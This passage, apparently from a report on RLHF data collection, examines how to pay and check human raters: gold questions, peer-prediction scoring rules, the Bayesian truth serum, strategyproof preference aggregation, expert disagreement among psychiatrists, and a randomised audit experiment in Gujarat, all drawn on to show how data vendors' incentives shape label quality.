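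*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a stricter version with a "skip" button. Each gold question a rater answers correctly multiplies her payment, and each one she skips reduces it. She can admit that she doesn't know an answer, but she can't earn much by skipping everything.

### What extra checks buy

If raters cared only about their average earnings, one check would be enough. The vendor in the earlier example could use a single gold question and add $200 for a right answer or deduct $200 for a wrong one. The rater would still do best by taking full care, but a single slip would cost her $400. Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk. The vendor can reduce that extra pay by using more questions, which makes the score less random.

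Liu and colleagues calculated how fast the cost falls. They compared the buyer's result with an ideal in which it could observe the rater's care directly, and called the difference the gap. With $n$ checks, the gap shrinks in proportion to the following:

$$\text{two-level bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear pay: } \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n}$$

A two-level bonus (a "binary contract") depends only on whether a rater passes or fails, while linear pay rises with the rater's score. The Fisher information, $\mathcal{I}$, measures how much one check reveals about how carefully a rater works.

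Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the gap to a tenth of its size under linear pay, but only to about a quarter under a two-level bonus. No contract can shrink the gap at a faster rate than linear pay. These rates hold for large numbers of checks and leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is better with only 20 checks.

The two-level bonus improves slowly because raters adjust how careful they are in response to it. If a rater's level of care were fixed above the pass mark, her chance of failing would fall exponentially as the vendor added gold questions. But a more reliable score lets her aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose the vendor in the example scales everything up 25 times, to 10,000 pairs, 500 gold questions and a pass mark of 400. The rater's best choice then drops from being careful on 82% of pairs to about 68%. To get her back to 82%, the vendor would have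 to raise the pass mark to around 440.

The quality of each check matters as much as the number of checks. Suppose pay is linear and the level of care that is best for the developer is 80%. If careful raters make the same choice 68% of the time when shown the same pair again, instead of 99%, the developer needs about 18 times as many repeated pairs to get the same result.

The results depend on the assumptions that raters dislike risk, that each increase in care is at least as burdensome as the last, and that checks are independent of one another. The developer also has to know how burdensome care is for a rater well enough to predict how she will respond to a contract. In practice, buyers mostly guess at this. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of research on people making decisions with AI, found that researchers set the maximum bonus by rough judgement. The model also assumes that a rater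 is equally likely to be careful on every pair, which is doubtful when some pairs take ten times as long as others.

### Experiments with gold questions and bonuses

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. For each of nine prompts, participants judged which of two answers was safer. Two of the nine were checks. Half of the participants got gold questions as their checks, and the other half got the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right, and the instructions warned that the checks looked like the other questions.

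| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real gold questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better. But the difference between the gaps is only about four points, and each person judged only seven other pairs, so one error lowered that person's accuracy by 14 points. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether gold questions make people more careful.

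In one of the instructed checks, the prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the added sentence told raters to choose the response that recommended posting hurtful comments. A rater who missed that sentence but read both responses and correctly picked the safer one would have failed the check.

The researchers recommend gold questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. Their experiment tested only the effect of appearance, since both types of check had certain answers and only one was easy to recognise. Their reason for wanting certain answers is theoretical, namely that a wrong answer to a close question is poor evidence of carelessness. They suggest selecting the pairs for which a reward model's confidence is highest. On most of six datasets, the model's choices matched the recorded labels for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by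 confidence. Up to one in ten of these pairs might still have a disputed answer, so the researchers advise having experts check the selection.

Studies that varied the bonus have found small effects on this kind of work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were 67.3% accurate with no bonus and 68.9% accurate with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters with AI help did slightly worse with a bonus. Unassisted raters who could earn a bonus scored higher on the items the AI model got wrong, which is where a developer most needs human raters. The accuracy bonus for judging building entrances, described earlier, added about two percentage points.

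Telling raters how accurate they are may help more than a bonus alone. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs and tried five ways of improving the results. Paying more for crowded photographs didn't help, and neither did a bonus after the task. The only method that worked was "visible gold", which shows workers their accuracy on gold questions (ones with known answers) as they go. The best version, which tested workers before and during the task and attached warnings and bonuses to the results, raised accuracy by about 7% over no visible gold. This feedback teaches workers to draw better boxes because the task has a correct answer, but on preference pairs it could teach raters to copy the developer's taste.

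### When raters can tell which questions are clear

A gold question can look like the other pairs and still be easy to spot, because its answer is obvious. Even a rater who doesn't know she is being checked will get every clear gold question right if she judges the easy pairs properly and flips a coin on the hard ones. With 120 hard pairs in a batch of 400, she would score 20 out of 20 on the gold questions and collect the bonus while guessing on 30% of her work. Her estimated η in the annotator model would be 100%.

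Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence makes this worse because the model tends to be confident about pairs that people find easy. The experiment on Prolific could not detect the problem because its seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers.

The developer needs gold questions that look difficult but that raters can answer correctly with careful work. The earlier ibuprofen question is an example, because the confident answer fools raters who skim but not those who look up the drug interaction. A pharmacist could write 20 such questions for $1,000 if each took half an hour at $100 an hour. That is $2 per rater if 500 raters see them, but the answers will leak sooner as more people see the questions.

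Harder questions also increase the number of careful raters who fail. A careful rater who isn't a pharmacist might get 85% of them right, and would then miss a pass mark of 16 about 17% of the time. The vendor could not tell her from a rater who knows every answer but is careful on only 70% of pairs. To better distinguish them, it could first test each rater on similar questions with plenty of time, then compare her later scores with her first. But a rater who expects this has a reason to do badly on the first test. Research can't settle the answer for some hard pairs, such as a choice between a blunt and a gentle reply to someone who is grieving, so the vendor can't use them as gold questions.

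### Careful raters who fail

When raters are scored against an expert's answers, honest disagreement can look like carelessness. A careful rater who agrees with the expert on 80% of pairs scores 80%. A rater who shares all of the expert's views but judges only 60% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest gets the same score on average. The careful rater would score higher by flipping a coin on the pairs where they disagree with the expert.

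Fleisig and colleagues measured this problem in two datasets. In one, 123 people, 19 of them known spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work. They ranked people by three common measures, each based largely on agreement with other raters, and removed those with the lowest scores.

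The filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no cut-off classified people better than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the three measures helped slightly, and they worked best when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4%. Beyond about 5%, all three moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. If a vendor knew that 15% of its raters were spammers and cut the bottom 15%, many of the people it removed would be honest.

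This evidence comes from only two datasets, because few of the 22 the researchers considered had kept the spammers' answers. Both also consist of opinions, on which disagreement is expected. On tasks with a correct answer, a rater who often disagrees with everyone else is more likely to be wrong.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model in which the true answer can differ between groups of raters. In simulations, it recovered the views of a minority with a quarter as much data as the majority, and largely distinguished their disagreement from spam. Standard models can wrongly classify these people as poor raters. But the method needs enough raters from each group on each item, and a vendor that buys three to five labels per pair will often have one minority rater or none.

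Sometimes the gold question is wrong. *SemStyle* required workers to get at least 70% of gold questions right, but revised or removed a few that workers consistently failed. Workers could also challenge an answer they thought was mistaken. Reviewing such appeals takes the vendor some expert time, but it lets a rater who spotted a dangerous answer say so without losing her bonus, and the vendor can correct the question before it penalises anyone else.

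## Paying for honest answers when no answer is known to be right

Nobody can look up whether a grieving user should get the blunt reply or the gentle one. The developer still wants an honest answer from the rater, but what counts as honest depends on why the developer is asking.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater. In the extension role, she answers as the developer would. In the evidence role, she reports what she believes about a fact or a community's opinions. In the authority role, she helps decide how the model should behave, as one member of a representative group, and the developer follows the group's decision even when the developer would have chosen differently. Coyne writes about choosing, instructing and checking raters, but the roles also call for different kinds of pay.

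| Role | Example question | Honest answer | Pay that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | What the developer would choose | Bonus for matching the developer's labels |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose right? | What the rater believes after checking | Bonus for matching a trusted expert |
| Evidence about opinions | Are these song lyrics offensive? | The rater's own reaction | Flat pay, or a bonus that doesn't penalise minority views |
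| Authority | Should the model take sides in a political dispute? | What the rater wants the model to do | Flat pay |

A bonus designed for a different rating role changes the question that raters answer. If a developer asks what people find offensive but pays raters for matching its own labels, the raters will report what they think the developer finds offensive.

Two projects from 2022 gave workers very different roles. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter the workers by agreement. A bonus for agreeing with the researchers would have suited OpenAI's project but defeated the purpose of Anthropic's. Coyne considers even OpenAI's instructions ambiguous, because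 they asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without saying by whose standard.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest way to pay for honesty without a known right answer is output agreement, which pays two raters whenever they give the same label. If two careful raters each label 90% of a model's answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and make their mistakes independently, they match on 82% of answers, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two raters who label everything "safe" without reading it match every time, even if 20% of the answers are unsafe, so they earn more than the careful raters.

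If only one rater is lazy and always says "safe", she matches her careful partner on 74% of answers instead of 82%, because the partner says "safe" 74% of the time. If the extra eight percentage points are worth the effort, careful work by both raters is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing her approach on her own. But both raters always saying "safe" is also an equilibrium, and it pays better for less work.

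When harmful answers are rarer, even a rater who enjoys careful work has a reason to lie. Suppose 95% of answers are safe. If a careful rater thinks an answer is harmful, there is only a 32% chance that she is right and a 36% chance that her partner will also call it harmful, so she is more likely to be paid if she says "safe". An agreement bonus would then suppress reports of rare harms, the reports the developer most wants.

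### Subtracting agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction that uses the raters' other labels:

$$\text{score} = \text{agreement on the same item} - \text{agreement across different items}$$

To score two raters, the buyer picks one answer that both judged, another that only the first judged and a third that only the second judged. The raters earn a point if their labels on the shared answer match, and lose a point if their labels on the other two match.

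When 80% of answers are safe, two careful raters give the same label to 82% of the answers they both rate. Each says "safe" 74% of the time and "unsafe" 26% of the time, so their labels on different answers match $0.74^2 + 0.26^2$, or about 61.5%, of the time. Raters who label honestly earn the difference between the two match rates, 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.205 points an item. Raters who always say "safe" match on every shared answer and on every pair of different answers, so they earn nothing. Raters who label at random also earn nothing on average, whatever their probability of saying "safe."

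Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that labels have two options, and that raters do better than chance when they try and don't know whom they are compared with. The rule improved on many earlier ones in the same family, called peer prediction, under which raters could earn more by all giving the same answer than by being honest.

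The rule becomes riskier for raters when harm is rare. When 95% of answers are safe, honesty earns only 0.061 points an item. If careful reading costs a rater 30 cents an item, a point has to be worth about $4.90 to cover this, compared with about $1.50 when 80% of answers are safe. Her average earnings are the same in both cases, but when 95% are safe, she can gain or lose almost $5 on one item. A developer could reduce the risk by adding more answers it suspects are harmful to the batch. If half of the answers were harmful, honesty would earn 0.32 points an item.

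A related rule, the peer truth serum, pays workers more for agreeing with each other on a rare label than on a common one. In experiments with crowd workers, *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* found that the rule could correct biases the workers shared and raise accuracy by up to 80%, though the gain on an ordinary task is likely to be smaller.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true label, even if nobody can see it. A question like whether a reply sounds condescending has no true label, and people who honestly disagree with the majority would lose money under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

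Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, addressed this by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}\right)$$

Suppose 30% of raters call a reply condescending, but the group predicted that 20% would. That 30% score ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. The 70% who found the reply acceptable score about −0.13, because the group had predicted 80%. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

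The method relies on people treating their own reaction as evidence of how others will react. A rater who finds the reply condescending will usually think that reaction is more common than other raters do. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common it is, so she expects to earn the most by giving her true opinion, even if she knows it's a minority view.

Paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful in studies reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, and the scoring heavily penalised anyone who claimed to recognise them.

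Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for online workers doing a content analysis. Workers became more accurate when they were asked to think about their peers' responses and had money at stake. Most other incentives had weak effects. This suggests that asking workers to predict their peers' answers can help, but it doesn't show that the payment formula made them honest, because imagining other people's answers may simply have led them to reread the material.

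The two questions can also help a buyer choose between answers. Suppose 60% of hurried raters prefer the confident but dangerous answer about ibuprofen, while the group predicted 75%. The safer answer then gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, because the raters who know about the drug interaction also expect most others to miss it. MIT News reports that picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than predicted, produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across subjects that included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses.

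However, the payment rule is poorly suited to preference data. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee holds only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit. Developers often buy only three to five labels per pair. A later version works with small groups, but it gives the maximum payment to a group that always gives the same answer. Both versions also assume that people already have an opinion to report, so neither is designed to pay for the effort of forming one.

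### When every rater picks the longer answer

Raters can beat Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction by basing their labels on a feature that is easy to see. In one example, each preference pair has an answer with a factual error, and the better answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time give matching labels 82% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs, so they earn the difference, 0.32 points a pair. Two raters who always choose the longer answer match every time on the same pair and half the time on different pairs, so they earn 0.5 points a pair without reading the answers.

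A careful rater among them does badly. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, she matches the others 58% of the time and earns 0.08 points. The raters don't need to conspire, because anyone who suspects that the others are choosing by length has a good reason to do the same.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. Nearly all the peer-prediction rules in the literature can be used without knowing in advance how raters' judgments are distributed. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the raters would earn more if they reported something they could all observe with little effort instead of their honest judgments. In the paper's main example, students grading one another's essays could base their grades on length, formatting or grammatical mistakes, which they can see at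 a glance.

A developer could subtract the agreement that comes from length, but raters could switch to another signal. A chatbot's opinion is especially useful to them because it is specific to each pair, easy to get and looks like a considered judgment. If most raters ask the same chatbot, the agreement bonus pays them for copying and penalises the few who read the pairs themselves.

Theory can't predict which equilibrium real people will reach. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

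### Adding trusted checks

Dasgupta and Ghosh found that even a small chance of being compared with a trusted, careful rater makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium. But their model assumes that careless raters observe nothing about an item, not even its length. If raters can all base their answers on a signal that takes little effort to observe, comparisons with the trusted rater must be frequent enough to outweigh what they earn by using that signal.

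Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer prediction altogether. The buyer pays a flat amount for most items, has a trusted evaluator judge a random sample, and pays raters for matching the evaluator on those. Suppose the evaluator is also right 90% of the time, and the buyer scores checked pairs with the same correction for chance. A careful rater earns 0.32 points on a checked pair and one who picks the longer answer earns 0.08, a gap of 0.24. If a point is worth $10 and careful reading costs 30 cents, the buyer has to check the share $p$ of pairs for which

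$$p \times \$10 \times 0.24 = \$0.30$$

which is 12.5%.

Suppose the buyer also pays $1 a point for agreement with other raters on the unchecked pairs. If the others all choose the longer answer, a rater who starts reading earns 42 cents less on every unchecked pair. The buyer would have to check about 26% of pairs before she earned more by reading than by choosing the longer answer too. It would have to check about 19% just for raters to earn as much when they all answer honestly as when they all choose the longer answer. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed.

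The proof accounts only for the checks, not for how much money the buyer pays out, which makes sense for students' grades but less for wages. Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, consider random checking on its own too wasteful at scale. Checking one pair in eight is expensive, but checking only one in 20 would mean raising the value of a point to $25, which makes a rater's pay depend more on chance. Still, Wright and other researchers had already used the approach for peer grading over three years of a large class and reported that it was effective.

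Trusted checks work for questions about facts or the developer's own standards, but not for questions about what nurses prefer, because no evaluator knows that better than the nurses do.

### Raters who want to change the model

A rater may care more about how the model turns out than about her pay. Suppose five raters want the model's bluntness to be 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developer uses the average, the model ends up at 4.6. The rater who wants 7 can claim to want 10 and raise the average to 5.2, which is closer to her ideal.

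She can exaggerate in the same way with preference pairs. By choosing the blunter answer 95% of the time instead of an honest 73%, she roughly triples the gap between the scores the reward model learns from her labels. Each label looks reasonable, so checking labels individually is unlikely to catch her.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can in the worst case make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

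Removing every incentive to misreport can make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best possible model, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. With five raters, the result can be a fifth as satisfying as the best model, however many labels are bought. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Obeying one rater goes badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and a fixed pair of options goes badly when nobody likes either.

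This is a worst case, and the developer can do better if it can adjust each trait without affecting the others. For that situation, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's preferences separately, taking the median for each trait and choosing a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. In the bluntness example, the median is 4, and the fifth rater can't raise it by claiming to want 10. But it's doubtful that a language model's traits can be adjusted separately, since blunter answers also tend to be shorter.

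The method also needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well each rater's pairs cover the possible answers, the guaranteed limit on the loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of traits, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of labels from each. Quadrupling the raters halves the first term, but each rater must then supply 16 times as many labels to keep the second from growing.

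Other researchers have designed payments that charge each rater for the loss her report causes everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. A vendor would have trouble explaining to a rater earning $20 an hour why her opinions had reduced her pay.

Most hired raters probably have little reason to try to steer a model, because each supplies a tiny share of the labels. The risk of steering seems greater with a small expert panel, or on a public site where a company's supporters can vote for its model. A bonus for careful work won't deter people who care most about how the finished model turns out.

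### People without a settled preference

A payment rule can draw out an honest preference only if the rater has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect any preference. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated identical or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale.

On three occasions, one person in PRISM gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, presumably because there was nothing in it to have an opinion about. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, someone gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and a differently worded version 0.

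Those are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies are common. In PRISM, 20% of the repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues compared differed by at least 15 points. The figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but it includes pairs of prompts that differed in harmfulness. On the pairs that meant the same thing, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. Carelessness could explain some of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

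In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, so the inconsistency didn't mostly cancel out over many raters, as it would have if it were random. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A person who rates almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Until somebody tests that, a bonus for giving the same label twice could make a dataset stricter by favouring strict raters, without making the labels more honest.

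Peer prediction also doesn't help people who have no opinion. Random labels earn nothing on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so a rater with no view of the "Hello" exchange would do better to base her label on a signal that others might also use. Paying the same for "no preference" as for a choice would let her be honest. The developer could also stop buying labels for exchanges like this one.

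### Experts who disagree on principle

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health messages. After practising together for 90 minutes, they rated eight qualities on detailed five-point scales. Depending on the quality, only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The usual minimum for acceptable reliability is 40%.

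The three psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their ratings were on average 0.60 points from the mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. Those distances are modest on a five-point scale, and reliability scores also fall when most responses are similar in quality. With so few psychiatrists, the study shows that experts can disagree seriously but not how common this is.

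The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about how well the chatbot stated its limits. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 96% of those a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, she said she gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Her ratings averaged about 2.1 and her colleague's about 3.8, so the midpoint of roughly 3 doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

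A bonus for agreement would have given the stricter psychiatrist a financial reason to abandon her standard. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction would not have protected her, because it pays almost nothing to someone who nearly always gives the same label. It pays a rater who gives every response a 2 on principle the same as one who does it to save time.

### When a bonus removes real disagreement

An agreement bonus removes real disagreement when raters can predict the majority's answer but hold a different view. Suppose all raters read carefully and know what they like, but 80% share one taste and 20% another, and the two groups disagree on a quarter of the pairs. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest majority rater earns 0.45 points a pair and an honest minority rater earns 0.30. A minority rater who reports the majority's taste instead of her own raises her earnings by half, to 0.45.

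If she does, the developer loses her opinion and can't tell that anything is missing. Measured agreement between raters rises, and the reward model is trained as if nearly everyone liked the same answers. Comparing raters only with others in their own group would remove the penalty, but the developer would have to know which groups matter for each question and hire enough people from each.

Coyne recommends splitting a rater's task into separate questions, which would also let the developer pay for each one differently. For the ibuprofen pair, the developer could pay a bonus if a pharmacist confirms that the rater identified the drug interaction, and a flat amount for saying which answer has the better tone. The flat amount gives the rater no reason to hide what she thinks of the tone.

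A developer that already pays raters a bonus for agreement could test its effect by randomly switching half of them to flat pay. If minority answers are rarer among the raters who still get the bonus, those raters may be hiding their opinions or making fewer mistakes. To tell which, the developer could show the flat-pay raters the same pairs again some days later and ask for their reasons. Minority answers that raters repeat and can explain are probably real opinions, and a bonus that makes those answers disappear is corrupting the data.

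## Who hires and pays the people who check

Gold questions, expert reviews and accuracy bonuses depend on a checker who wants to find mistakes. Suppose a reviewer at a data vendor sees that a rater has approved the dangerous answer about ibuprofen. The vendor has to deliver 10,000 labels tonight, and sending this label back would take time and cost the vendor money. If her manager judges her by how much work she gets through, she has a conflict of interest, because her job is to report the mistake but she does better by accepting the label.

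Credit ratings provide some evidence that such conflicts affect results. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), who cite this comparison in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the problem with a randomised experiment on pollution auditors.

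### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. Since the scheme began in 1996, the factory has chosen and paid the firm. As safeguards, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports.

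Low audit prices suggested that auditors often skipped the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues chose about half at random for a new arrangement.

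| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Source of the fee | The factory | A central pool |
| Size of the fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None that affect the auditor | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

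Staff from engineering colleges repeated each auditor's measurements at the same spot in the factory, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

The accuracy formula averaged the gaps between an auditor's readings and the repeat measurements across pollutants, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too low for another. A data vendor copying the scheme should count errors in both directions so that a reviewer can't make up for passing ten bad labels by rejecting ten good ones.

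### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. In repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

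The new arrangement reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still cheated. Overall, auditors reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. If a vendor replaces its lenient reviewers but keeps rewarding leniency, the new reviewers may be lenient too.

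Factories also polluted less when their auditors reported more accurately. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. These factories probably cut the most because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over.

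A few extremely dirty factories under the usual arrangement also make the average effect look larger. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those factories had a history of violations.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or repeat measurements would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts probably need the others. Repeat measurements do less good if factories can still choose an auditor known for leniency. If the fee rises and nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the factory. An auditor assigned at random still can't afford to take the samples if the fee is too low.

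The bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect is slightly easier to isolate. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and the other factories showed no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so another change at the start of that year could explain the jump.

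The bonus was too small to explain everything. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than not measuring at all. An honest auditor in the top group, paid 52,500 rupees, would therefore keep 26,500, less than the 35,000 kept by one who invented every reading and ended up in the bottom group. Auditors who did the work presumably also feared losing their certificates or future assignments. In an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

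Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have found ways to collude with the people repeating their measurements.

### Certifiers of forest carbon

Sellers of carbon credits also choose and pay the auditors who verify the credits. The forest projects described earlier claimed about ten times as much avoided deforestation as independent estimates support, and their certifiers had little reason to question a high baseline. Swinfield and colleagues consider it critical to move the assessment to parties with no stake in the result, but they don't think that is enough.

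A second team in Gujarat could put its instruments in the same chimney, but no team can measure the deforestation that would have happened without a carbon project. A neutral certifier could record a forest's actual losses correctly and still approve far too many credits if the rules allowed an inflated baseline. Swinfield and colleagues therefore also want certifiers to compare each project's results afterward with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. Independent reviewers of AI data face a similar limit. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the more confident answer, an honest reviewer who follows them will approve the wrong label whenever the more confident answer is worse.

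### From the developer to the rater

Dzieza also describes how an order for data moves through a vendor. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to recruit chemists. The vendor's team leads hand out tasks, the chemists complete them, and reviewers check the results. After receiving a batch, the developer pauses the work to see how the data affect the model. It may then order more, change the instructions or cancel. New instructions often make tasks take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

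| Party | What earns more | What bad data cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A better model | A worse model, and the price of the data |
| Vendor | Accepted batches at low cost | Future orders, if the developer notices |
| Team lead | Projects finished on time | A reprimand, if someone traces the problem |
| Reviewer | Items reviewed quickly | Her place, if a later check exposes her |
| Rater | Hours logged or items finished | Her place, if a reviewer rejects her work |

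Contracts vary and are seldom public, so the entries for team leads and reviewers are partly inferred from workers' accounts of deadlines and dismissals. The model's users also bear some of the loss, for example when someone takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's bad advice, but they have no say in how the vendor pays its reviewers.

When a vendor's own reviewer finds a bad label, the vendor has a conflict of interest because it can save money by sending the label anyway. Suppose a replacement costs the vendor $1. If the developer inspects a fifth of the labels and only asks for the bad ones it finds to be replaced, sending a bad label costs the vendor 20 cents on average. The developer would have to add a $4 penalty for each bad label it finds to make sending one cost the vendor as much as replacing it at once.

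Vendors also have a reason to check work carefully, because they fear losing customers. They compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from about half a dozen AI companies, so one disappointed developer can seriously damage a vendor's business. A factory auditor in Gujarat who lost a client, by contrast, had many others to approach. But if a batch of data barely improves the model, the developer can't easily tell whether careless raters, lenient reviewers or its own instructions were at fault.

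### Deadlines and monitoring software

In the accounts Dzieza collected, vendors monitor raters' time more closely than their judgment. Mercor required workers to install Insightful, a program that recorded what they did on their computers. The program could mark time as unproductive, and Mercor could then deduct that time from their pay. It also prompted workers to say whether they were working if they stopped typing for a few minutes, as they might while carefully reading a long answer.

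Chris (a pseudonym), a television producer, said that colleagues who admitted going over the target time on a difficult task were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the program off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when a task ran over. If a task with a three-hour target takes him five hours, the record shows three. A manager who relies on that record will think the target is reasonable, and may quote the developer a price for the next batch based on that target.

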